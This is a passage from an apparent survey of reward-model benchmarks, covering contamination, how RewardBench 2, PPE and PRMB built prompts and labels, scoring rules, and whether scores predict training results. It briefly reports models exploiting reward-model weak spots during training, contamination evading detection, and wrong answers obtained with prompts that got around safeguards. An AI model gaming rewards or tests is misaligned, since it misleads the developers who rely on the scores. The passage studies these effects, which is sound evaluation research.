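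Outsiders can't run these checks if a developer keeps the training data private. Lambert found the 2024 overlap because Skywork had published its dataset, and RewardBench's leaderboard then flagged the models known to have trained on it. A developer who had kept the same data secret would have avoided the flag. Wang argues that this puts open developers at a disadvantage and gives others a reason to hide their data.

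The alternative is to look for signs of contamination in the trained model. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on language models that reason before they answer. The researchers trained models on half the questions from six tests and measured how well each method could tell those questions from the other half. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect.

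One common way to detect contamination is to flag questions whose answers the model gives unusually high probability. This method scored 75.5% at first, but only 61.3% after brief reinforcement learning on other questions. The extra training hid the contamination, but the models kept most of the benefit of having seen the test. Most detection methods did little better than guessing on models that were already good at reasoning before they were contaminated. Contamination raised one model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1% and left almost no detectable trace.

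These methods mostly depend on the text a model generates or the probabilities it gives to words. An ordinary reward model returns only a score, so the methods can't be applied to it directly. Outsiders can still change an irrelevant detail in a test item, as Zhilin Wang did, and see whether the score changes. This can show that a reward model depends on that detail, but finding out where it learned to do so usually requires the training data.

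## How new human-written prompts are collected and checked

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by testing reward models on unpublished prompts, as RewardBench 2 does for most of its items. Such prompts come without correct answers, so the benchmark's makers have to establish the answers themselves. The prompts are also no longer unseen once the benchmark is public.

### From chat log to test prompt

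WildChat is a research project that offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website. In return, users agreed to let the researchers collect their conversations anonymously. The project published about a million of them in 2024 and a larger set of about 3.2 million in 2025. Other benchmarks and training datasets already use the published conversations. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used conversations that the project had not released.

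WildChat's users are the people who found the site and accepted its terms. The researchers recorded users' approximate locations, but not their ages, jobs or reasons for asking. Free access probably attracted many people who didn't want to pay for ChatGPT.

Malik and colleagues scored the prompts with QuRater, a language model that rates text quality, and sorted them with a topic classifier. They inspected prompts by hand before assigning them to the benchmark's domains. This produced about 3,000 candidates, which further manual checks reduced to the final 1,865.

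QuRater's developers built it to select training data for language models, so it may favour well-written, informative requests over the short or garbled ones that people also send. Some informal prompts remain, such as a question about the atomic bomb with no capital letter or question mark.

The team ruled out overlap with twenty downstream evaluations using a toolkit AI2 had developed for its Tulu 3 language models. That check didn't cover the rest of the web. The prompt about the angles of a triangle, for example, sounds like homework, and if the user copied it from a worksheet, the question and its answer may well be online already.

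### How much of the benchmark is new

RewardBench 2 has six domains, with prompts from three kinds of source:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | Basis for the right answer | Labels checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Chatbot users | Only one response answers the original prompt | The method, not every item |
| Factuality | 475 | Chatbot users | Two LLM judges agree | A selection |
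| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot | GPT-4o applies written criteria | Every item |
| Math | 183 | Chatbot users | Most common answer among several models | Every item |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Chatbot users, with an added instruction | A program checks the instruction | Every item |
| Ties | 102 | The team, with help from AI models | The team's own answers | Every item |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the final score, so the four domains with chatbot users' prompts make up two-thirds of it. A prompt in Precise Instruction Following affects the score about three times as much as one in Focus.

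The safety prompts are the main exception to the claim that the prompts are unseen. Malik and colleagues adapted the prompts, categories and grading criteria from CoCoNot, which came out in 2024. They left out four categories that developers disagree about, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person.

Other developers could have trained on CoCoNot's prompts before RewardBench 2 appeared, but the published scores show no obvious advantage from doing so. The top reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.7% on Safety, which uses CoCoNot's prompts, and 98.4% on Focus, which uses new ones. Because the domains differ in difficulty, this comparison can't rule out a small effect.

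The instruction-following prompts are only partly new. Malik and colleagues took users' questions and added instructions from the list used for IFBench, a test of how well language models follow precise instructions. For example, one prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The team matched instructions to questions by hand, because a rule about naming variables, for instance, only makes sense for code. They also dropped some of the strictest instructions, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the responses much worse.

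The label depends on the added instruction, which RewardBench 2 shares with IFBench. A reward model that is good at noticing missing emojis could score higher on both tests, even though the users' questions are different. A search for matching prompts could easily miss this connection.

Agreement between this domain and IFBench would therefore be weak evidence that a reward model can judge other kinds of instructions. Malik and colleagues used a different test, IFEval, when they compared RewardBench 2 with downstream evaluations, so this overlap doesn't undermine their results. The overlap would matter to a developer who chose a reward model using RewardBench 2 and then tested the policy model on IFBench.

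### Finding answers without an answer key

Questions that people type into chatbots don't come with known solutions, as MATH problems do. The user's next message usually doesn't show whether the reply was good either. Peng and colleagues examined 10,000 such messages from WildChat and found that 82% gave no clear verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Even a clear verdict applies only to the reply that the user saw, so it can't be used to label new responses to the same prompt.

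For Factuality, GPT-4o labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate, and the team grouped one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the team discarded the item if GPT-4o had labelled that response inaccurate. This removed about 30% of the items, probably including many of the questions whose facts are hardest to judge.

Claude's score on the finished benchmark raises doubts about this filter. The team kept only Factuality items on which Claude had picked the chosen response. But when Malik and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge, it scored only 73.3% on these items. That is barely above the roughly 70% of items on which Claude and GPT-4o had agreed before the filter.

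The test's instructions were to pick the best response or rate each one, rather than to pick the most accurate response. This may explain much of the gap. If it doesn't, Claude's judgments vary so much that a single agreement with GPT-4o is weak evidence that a label is right.

The prompts in Math range from school geometry to university-level calculus and chemistry. The team sampled five answers from each of eight models and took the most common answer as correct. This can go wrong when several models make the same mistake. For example, if 16 of the 40 answers gave the same wrong result, 14 gave the right one and the other ten all differed, the vote would select the wrong result.

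Each item also needs three incorrect responses, so the method favours prompts on which the models disagree, and the vote is least reliable on those prompts. Marking the responses was also difficult, because correct answers to a user's question can differ in their units, rounding or length. The team used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to compare each response with the winning answer, but it also made mistakes, so they checked all 732 responses in the 183 items by hand.

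In Precise Instruction Following, a program can check whether a response obeys the added instruction, but people still had to confirm that obeying it hadn't made the chosen response worse in other ways. For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote each user's prompt, and responses to the rewritten prompts became the rejected responses. In the atomic bomb item, the chosen response gives reasons for and against using the bomb, while one rejected response discusses the bomb's effects on the environment.

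The team didn't check every label by hand for Factuality and Focus, which together make up 970 items (52% of the benchmark). This is probably a minor problem for Focus. A reward model that scores 98.4% disagrees with fewer than 2% of the labels, so few of them can be wrong unless the model makes the same errors. The best score on Factuality in the paper is 87.2%, so more of its labels could be wrong.

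Checking by hand also limits the number of prompts in each domain, which makes the scores less precise. A score of 70% on Math has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and a score of 40% on Precise Instruction Following has a margin of about eight.

### Whose requests these are

Prompts from real users don't necessarily represent typical use. Malik and colleagues selected prompts to fit their domains, so the share of mathematics in the benchmark reflects their choices rather than how often people ask about it. None of the six domains is devoted to programming, although it is a common use of chatbots.

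A few heavy users can also supply a large share of a chat log. Someone who sends the same kind of request hundreds of times adds many prompts but little variety. Frick and colleagues report how many people cast the votes in PPE's preference set, but Malik and colleagues don't report how many users wrote their prompts.

Peng and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size from WildChat, one with ten times as many users as the other. Reward models trained on the set with more users were consistently more accurate on RM-Bench. This doesn't show how many users a test needs, but benchmark makers could easily limit the number of prompts from each user and report how many users they included.

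### After the prompts become public

RewardBench 2's data has an open licence that lets others reuse it if they give credit. This allows researchers to inspect the items, but also makes it easy for the prompts to end up in training data, deliberately or by accident. A developer could also train on the test prompts without downloading RewardBench 2 if a later WildChat release includes the conversations the prompts came from.

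Developers already train reward models on WildChat data. WildReward, for example, was trained on users' reactions to the chatbot's replies. It may not have been trained on RewardBench 2's prompts, which came from WildChat conversations that were unreleased when Malik and colleagues built the benchmark. But because its training data came from users of the same website, the prompts may resemble that data more than they resemble other reward models' training data.

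Familiarity with WildChat users would be a smaller advantage than a leaked label. WildReward's training data contains ratings of ChatGPT's original replies, while RewardBench 2 compares new responses, mostly from other models. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on RewardBench, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench, so their results can't show whether experience with WildChat users helps on RewardBench 2.

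Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Most of the drop probably comes from harder items and from having four responses to choose from instead of two, rather than from familiar prompts inflating the older scores, because the drop is much the same for models with different histories. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B fell 18.6 points, from 95.1 to 76.5. In Malik and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the 14 reward models that the team had not deliberately made bad fell by about 19 points on average, although the team hadn't tuned them to RewardBench.

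### PRMB's counselling prompts

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) also describe the prompts in *PRMB* as unseen, but obtained them differently. PRMB tests whether reward models can recognise good replies in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The prompts come from 118 cases with six sessions each. Some cases come from textbooks and the American Psychological Association's website, and others from DiaCBT, a dataset of artificial counselling sessions.

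The team made 13,893 prompts from these cases, about 118 per case. Each prompt contains an instruction to act as the counsellor, summaries of the earlier and current sessions, and the most recent exchanges. The summaries are new text, so the exact prompts were probably unpublished, but the cases were already public. Prompts from the same case also share much of their content.

More importantly, the correct answers were public too. The chosen response is what the counsellor said in the original case, and the team produced the rejected responses by instructing language models to make subtle mistakes, such as judging the client or not listening. A model could have been trained on a textbook that contains the chosen response. RewardBench's overlap with Skywork's data was less serious in this respect, because only the prompts appear to have leaked.

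The labels seem sound. Three licensed CBT practitioners each judged 200 pairs and agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of them. The most accurate reward model, an eight-billion-parameter model from AI2, agreed with the labels on 86.5% of all pairs.

PRMB ranks some reward models very differently from RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and AI2's model scored 72.8, but on PRMB AI2's model came first and Skywork's came 14th of 16. This may be because counselling requires different abilities. Differences in writing style could also affect the ranking, since PRMB's chosen responses come from case records and its rejected ones from language models.

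Zhou and colleagues also tested whether PRMB predicts how well reward models choose among 16 new replies. PRMB's ranking of the reward models had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking on this task, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published figures imply a sample of nine reward models, far too few to show that PRMB is the better predictor.

This test also favours PRMB, because it scored replies by how closely their wording matched the original counsellor's. PRMB uses original counsellors' replies as its correct answers, so the two tests reward similar things even when the prompts differ.

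Of the other 2026 benchmarks, RMGAP uses new prompts written by a language model, and Personalized RewardBench reuses questions from LaMP-QA. New wording from a language model makes a prompt harder to find in training data, but it doesn't show what real users would ask.

### Keeping a benchmark fresh

The most direct remedy is to collect new prompts regularly, as Frick and colleagues proposed for PPE. This would be slower for a correctness benchmark such as RewardBench 2, because each new edition would need its answers established and checked.

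New editions could include some old items to make scores easier to compare across editions and to help detect contamination. If most reward models score about the same on the old and new items, but one scores 85% on the old items and 70% on the new ones, its developers may have trained on the old items or tuned the model to them.

Benchmark makers can also keep the items secret and test other developers' models themselves. Developers then can't train on the items, but they can still submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Secrecy works less well for LLM judges that run on another company's servers, because each test sends the items to that company.

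Outsiders also can't check hidden items for mistakes. Wu and colleagues could find the formatting flaw in RewardBench's mathematics items, and Zhilin Wang could run his test on JudgeBench, only because the items were public. Benchmark developers could publish a sample and keep the rest hidden, but flaws in the hidden part would be harder to find.

Policy models may have been trained on the problems used to test them, and writing new prompts for reward models doesn't fix that. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes experiments in which reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's test results even with random rewards or incorrect labels. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 gained less, a difference the survey attributes to probable overlap between Qwen's training data and the tests.

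If that explanation is right, a useless reward model could appear to improve Qwen. A benchmark that correctly gave the reward model a low score would then seem to be a poor predictor.

Because of this concern, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose the tests in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* by release date. They trained a judge called RM-NLHF to write critiques like those of human annotators before it picks a response. Its base models came out in January 2025, so they used only tests released no earlier than a month before that. This excluded RewardBench, RM-Bench, PPE, JudgeBench and RMB, and left seven newer tests.

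A recent release date protects against contamination of the base model, but the reward model then goes through further training. RM-NLHF's training data included 36,255 pairs from HelpSteer3 and 12,000 from LitBench, a dataset of creative writing with readers' votes. The team also tested it on separate parts of both datasets. The table compares the smaller RM-NLHF with a version of RRM built on the same base model:

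| Test | Released | Training data from the same dataset | RM-NLHF | RRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | July 2025 | Yes | 65.8 | 53.8 | 12.0 |
| HelpSteer3 | May 2025 | Yes | 73.8 | 67.9 | 5.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | June 2025 | No | 57.6 | 50.8 | 6.8 |
| WPB | October 2025 | No | 55.2 | 51.6 | 3.6 |
| SCAN-HPD | May 2025 | No | 68.2 | 66.4 | 1.8 |
| HREF | December 2024 | No | 69.3 | 67.8 | 1.5 |
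| WQ-LMArena | April 2025 | No | 54.2 | 54.2 | 0.0 |

RM-NLHF's average lead over RRM is 8.9 points on the two tests with related training data and 2.7 points on the other five. Its lead on RewardBench 2 suggests that familiar data doesn't fully explain the difference. A version that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data without rewarding good critiques did worse on all seven tests. This is better evidence for their method than the comparison with RRM, because both versions had the same advantage from familiar data.

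A test's prompts can also be older than its release date suggests. RewardBench 2 satisfies the team's rule, but its safety prompts come from a 2024 dataset and are older than the base models. The rule also protects only those base models. GPT-5, which had the highest average in the team's comparison, came out in August 2025, after six of the seven tests. RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, so under this rule it is already too old for any base model released after July 2025.

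## How candidate responses and scoring rules shape the score

The same question can be easy or hard for a reward model, depending on how the benchmark's makers produced the wrong answers and how many wrong answers the scoring rule requires the right one to outscore.

### Natural and induced errors

Benchmark makers can sample ordinary responses and keep the ones that are wrong, or they can instruct a language model to make mistakes. Malik and colleagues compared versions of RewardBench 2's Factuality domain with only natural errors, only induced errors and a mixture, and found that natural errors were the hardest for reward models to spot. The paper doesn't report the size of the difference.

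One item is a question about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. A rejected response includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes, which reads like an error made on request. By contrast, language models make natural errors because they assign a high probability to the wrong claim, and a reward model built on a similar language model may well do the same.

The team used both natural and induced errors because natural errors alone would have left too few items. The paper reports 213 natural and 269 induced errors, a total of 482, although the domain has 475 prompts.

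Wrong answers were also scarce in the Safety domain, because most recent language models refuse the requests they should refuse. To get more, the team added weak models, including one with half a billion parameters, and used instructions that got around other models' safeguards. Some rejected responses may therefore be badly written as well as unsafe, which would make them easier to spot.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark introduces errors. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on mathematical proofs written in a language a computer can check, with errors planted in five ways. One judge, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, scored 94% when the error involved inserted Python code but 20% when it involved a justification in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied less, from 52% to 78%. The benchmark has 250 pairs, or about 50 per method if they are evenly divided, so only the larger gaps are meaningful.

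Frick and colleagues avoided induced errors in PPE because these look different from the mistakes a reward model encounters during training. But superficial features such as length can also help identify natural errors. On PPE's programming problems, always picking the longer response was right only 31% of the time, so always picking the shorter one would have scored about 69% without any understanding of the code. That is more than all but one of the reward models and judges scored in the paper's comparison.

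### Preference for the base model's writing

A reward model may also give higher scores to text that resembles the output of the language model it was built from. Malik and colleagues tested this with responses from eight language models to each of 977 prompts. Each reward model ranked the eight responses, and the team averaged the ranks separately for reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen.

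Differences in quality among the eight language models don't distort the comparison, because the Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models scored the same responses. For example, if Llama's responses rank second on average among Llama-based reward models and third among Qwen-based ones, the quality of the responses can't explain the gap.

The team found that reward models had a slight but statistically significant preference for text from their own base model or a close relative. This preference remained when the team separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's responses higher. That data includes responses by Tulu, so the reward models probably learned some of this preference from it.

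If most of a benchmark's chosen responses came from Llama, Llama-based reward models would have an unfair advantage. RewardBench 2 therefore uses responses from 20 models, with five to twelve models in each domain except Ties. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend taking incorrect responses from different language models.

When the responses in an item come from different models, a reward model could find the correct answer by recognising a stronger model's style. Malik and colleagues found no clear change in difficulty when they took all four responses in a Factuality item from one model instead. Scores on the different versions of the domain correlated above 0.85.

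They did use a single model per item for Precise Instruction Following. Otherwise, an item might compare a poor answer that obeys the instruction with an excellent one that ignores it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

### One chosen response against three rejected ones

Comparing one chosen response with three rejected ones instead of one lowers the random baseline from 50% to 25%, which leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score.

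It might seem that a random scorer should get only 12.5%, since the chosen response has to win three comparisons and $0.5^3 = 0.125$. But multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the comparisons are independent, and these all use the same score for the chosen response. If that score beats one rejected response, it is probably high, which makes it more likely to beat the next. For random scores, the calculation is

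$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{3}{4} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Real results show the same effect. On RMB's helpfulness prompts, the model in *Diffusion Reward Models* picked the best response 80.0% of the time from two candidates and 68.2% from three. Squaring 80.0% gives only 64.0%. On the harmlessness prompts, its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.5%, while squaring 74.5% gives 55.5%.

A reward model's pairwise accuracy $a$ doesn't determine its accuracy with four responses, but it does set limits:

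$$1 - 3(1-a) \;\le\; \text{best-of-4 accuracy} \;\le\; a.$$

A model that gets 90% of the pairs right gets between 70% and 90% of the items right. Its item score is near 70% if its errors fall on different items and 90% if they all fall on the same ones.

LLM judges can have a different baseline for random guessing. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each of RewardBench 2's four-response items into three comparisons and counts the item as correct only if all three are right. For a reward model with fixed scores, this is the same as requiring the chosen response to score highest. A judge that guesses independently on each comparison would pass 12.5% of the items, so results from this method aren't directly comparable with those from a judge that sees all four responses together.

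Judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 often give several the same rating. Malik and colleagues award half a point if the chosen response ties with one other for first place, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie. A judge that gives every response a 7 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing.

### Questions with several right answers

RewardBench 2's Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

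The Ties score combines two tests. The first is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second is whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. The paper doesn't give the weights of the two tests.

Here are some invented scores for three reward models, with only three of the seven colors:

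| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 5.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Green (correct) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Lowest correct minus incorrect | 2.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Highest minus lowest correct | 0.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Correct answers all higher? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap to incorrect answer larger? | Yes | No | No |

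Model B would get full marks on an ordinary accuracy test, but it could cause trouble in reinforcement learning. A policy model would gain only 0.5 by changing its answer from brown to violet, and another 5.0 by changing from violet to red, so training would reward it much more for always saying "red" than for giving a correct answer instead of a wrong one.

A judge that only names the best response can't take the second test, because calculating a gap requires scores. *VERA* (2026), a method for training LLM judges, had its judges pick one response in the Ties items and warns that its averages aren't comparable with published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* excluded Ties and set aside another 500 items for developing its method, leaving 1,263 of the original 1,865 for testing.

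Leaving out Ties can change the ranking. In Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks sixth with an average of 78.4. Without Ties, its average would be 79.5 and it would rank third.

### PPE's metrics

Frick and colleagues report a reward model's accuracy on individual votes and the correlation between its ranking of the 20 chatbots and the voters' ranking. They also report confidence measures, which test whether the reward model separates the chatbots clearly and whether it is overconfident.

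The table gives results for one reward model and two LLM judges. The names in brackets are the judging prompts.

| Metric | Athene-RM-70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro (ArenaHard) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Win-rate correlation | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Separability | 84.7% | 83.2% | 74.2% |
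| Confidence agreement | 93.9% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Spearman correlation compares the chatbots' positions in the two rankings. Kendall correlation measures how consistently the two rankings put each pair of chatbots in the same order. Twenty chatbots make 190 pairs, so Athene-RM-70B's 0.82 means it put 173 pairs in the voters' order and reversed 17. The win-rate correlation is more detailed because it compares how often each chatbot beat each of the others.

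Separability is the share of chatbot pairs that a reward model can tell apart with statistical confidence. Confidence agreement measures whether the model ranks clearly different chatbots in the same order as the voters do. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so it penalises confident mistakes most. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.81, and a 60% forecast has 0.36.

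The main tool for the correctness set is a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the response the reward model scores highest is correct as K, the number of responses to choose from, rises from 1 to 32. With more responses, at least one is more likely to be correct, but the reward model is also more likely to overrate a wrong one. If a reward model's accuracy peaks at 70% with eight responses and falls to 62% with 32, its maximum score is 70% and its end score is 62%. Frick and colleagues found that many reward models' curves fell like this on programming problems.

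They also report the average squared gap between each curve and that of a perfect selector, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, after each prompt's scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the pairwise test also given to LLM judges, the team drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

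### Right on two-thirds of the votes

All three models in the table miss about a third of the votes, yet two of them rank the chatbots with a Spearman correlation above 0.9. Suppose a judge matches each vote with probability $a$, whichever chatbot won. If voters prefer a chatbot in a share $w$ of its battles, the judge will prefer it in a share

$$w' = \frac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(w - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

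With $a = 2/3$, a chatbot that wins 60% of the votes gets 53.3% of the judge's verdicts, and one that wins 40% gets 46.7%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 6.7 but don't change their order.

The number of battles then determines how likely chance is to outweigh the smaller gap. Over 1,600 battles, a typical chance error in each win rate is a little over one percentage point, so the judge will almost never rank these two chatbots in the wrong order. It would do so about one time in six for chatbots with win rates of 60% and 55%. A judge like this gets most of the ranking right and makes its mistakes among chatbots with similar win rates.

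This works only if the errors are spread evenly across the chatbots. If a judge consistently overrates one chatbot's style, more battles make the wrong ranking more precise. Gemini and Claude have almost the same accuracy in the table, but Gemini reversed nine of the 190 chatbot pairs and Claude reversed 27. Claude's errors with that prompt probably favoured particular chatbots more than Gemini's did.

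A high ranking correlation therefore doesn't show that a judge is reliable on individual responses, which is what best-of-N sampling needs.

### Current scores and remaining headroom

The best model in Malik and colleagues' paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 on RewardBench 2. The table compares its scores with the best in each domain among the 21 leading models:

| Domain | Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Best score | Model with the best score |
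|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B |
| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 66.3 | Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.9 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 98.4 | Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.6 | LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B |
| Average | 84.1 | 88.2 | |

The leading models score close to the maximum on Safety and Focus, so these scores do little to distinguish them. Most of the room for improvement is in Precise Instruction Following, where a perfect score would raise Skywork's average by 5.6 points.

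*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher result. Its system gives an LLM judge a written procedure and lets it consult scoring criteria, checklists and software tools as needed. With Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, the system averaged 85.0 on RewardBench 2, compared with 81.1 for the same judge alone. Putting general evaluation resources directly into the judge's prompt lowered the score to 77.7, so the gain seems to depend on selecting the relevant ones.

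The system reached 86.0 when the judge also received evidence specific to each item, but that test is easier than the standard one. An average near 85 has a margin of error of about two points, so 85.0 and 84.1 are effectively equal. The comparison also omits Skywork's 40M model, so 85.0 may not be the record.

An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* reports that an adaptation step cut a 14B judge's Safety accuracy from 81.1% to 57.3%, while its average on RewardBench 2 rose from 67.1% to 67.4% because of gains in other domains.

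RM-Bench has less headroom left. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for its easy, normal and hard comparisons, the last of which give the wrong answer the more elaborate style:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
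| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons fell from 47 points for the older model to 10 for the ordinary V2 Llama model and 4 for the 40M version. Zhilin Wang's doubts about the 40M model's JudgeBench score are a reason to be cautious about its RM-Bench score too, but the other V2 models also improved considerably.

### Why RewardBench 2 scores are lower

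The 20-point drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 could have causes other than the new prompts, because Malik and colleagues also changed the domains, the methods of producing wrong answers and the number of responses per prompt.

Increasing the number of responses from two to four lowers a random scorer's expected score by 25 points, but it lowers a strong reward model's score by less. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1 on RewardBench. If it had that accuracy on every pair in a four-response test, the limits given earlier would put its score between 85.3 and 95.1. It scored 76.5 on RewardBench 2, so the extra responses can explain at most 9.8 points of the 18.6-point drop. This calculation is approximate because the two benchmarks average over different domains and Ties has its own scoring rule.

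The rest could come from unfamiliar prompts or harder responses. Results on RM-Bench suggest that harder responses alone can lower scores a lot, because RM-Bench, like RewardBench, compares two responses at a time and takes its prompts mostly from the same sources. The 14 reward models that Malik and colleagues had not deliberately made bad scored an average of 15 points lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, and each scored at least 10 points lower. On RewardBench 2, they scored about 19 points lower than on RewardBench.

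New prompts may still account for part of the drop. To measure how much, researchers would need to compare old and new prompts of similar difficulty, using the same scoring rule and responses from the same models.

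## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

A benchmark helps a developer choose a reward model if models that score well on it also pick better responses or train better chatbots. Researchers check this by using many reward models and comparing the results with the models' benchmark scores. Frick and colleagues did this for PPE with human voters, and Malik and colleagues for RewardBench 2 with automatic tests. Both report that their benchmark predicts results, but how well it does so depends heavily on how developers use the reward models and which ones the researchers compare.

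### PPE's experiment with nine reward models

Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They list the use of DPO instead of PPO as a limitation. They took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH, and used Llama to generate 16 responses to each prompt. Each reward model then ranked the responses. The top-ranked response became the chosen response, and the rejected response came from a random position in the ranking. The team used the same random positions for all nine reward models, so the training sets differed only because the reward models ranked the responses differently.

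The team then put the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors compared two anonymous models at a time and cast 12,190 votes, which the team converted into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. The table lists those scores alongside two of the PPE metrics (accuracy on individual votes and the Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking of 20 chatbots).

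| Reward model used in training | Arena score | Accuracy on PPE's votes | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (unmodified Llama) | 1178 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
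| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

The best reward model raised Llama's score by 38 points, enough to beat the original model in about 55% of comparisons. With four of the nine reward models, Llama's score ended slightly lower than it started, but each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so these four may have made no difference.

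Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. The paper's headline correlation is 0.77, but the accuracies and Arena scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.71, so the higher figure probably refers to one class of prompts or a combination of classes. Average accuracy on PPE's correctness set has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores.

How well a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots, however, did not predict the performance of the model trained with it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the voters' ranking but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the model trained with it was among the weakest. DPO learns from choices between individual responses, so a reward model that is right only on average gives it many wrong examples.

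RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome. The same Skywork model scored 93.8 on RewardBench, while OffsetBias scored 89.0 but trained a much better model. Frick and colleagues had picked high scorers, so the result is weak evidence about whether RewardBench can separate good reward models from bad ones. It does suggest that a few extra points near the top of the 2024 leaderboard were a poor predictor of how well a reward model would work in training.

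Nine reward models are too few to measure any of these correlations precisely. An observed correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, the correlation between accuracy and Arena score falls to about 0.28. Four of PPE's authors had helped to create Athene, so an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

The team's main charts cover 74 combinations, with five metrics on each of five correctness tests and seven metrics on each of seven classes of human votes. With nine reward models, a useless metric would show a correlation above 0.67 about one time in 40, so one or two of the 74 could look good by luck. Accuracy was a good predictor across many classes of prompt, so luck is less likely to explain the general finding than the exact figure.

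A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena scores better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak during training.

### One platform from start to finish

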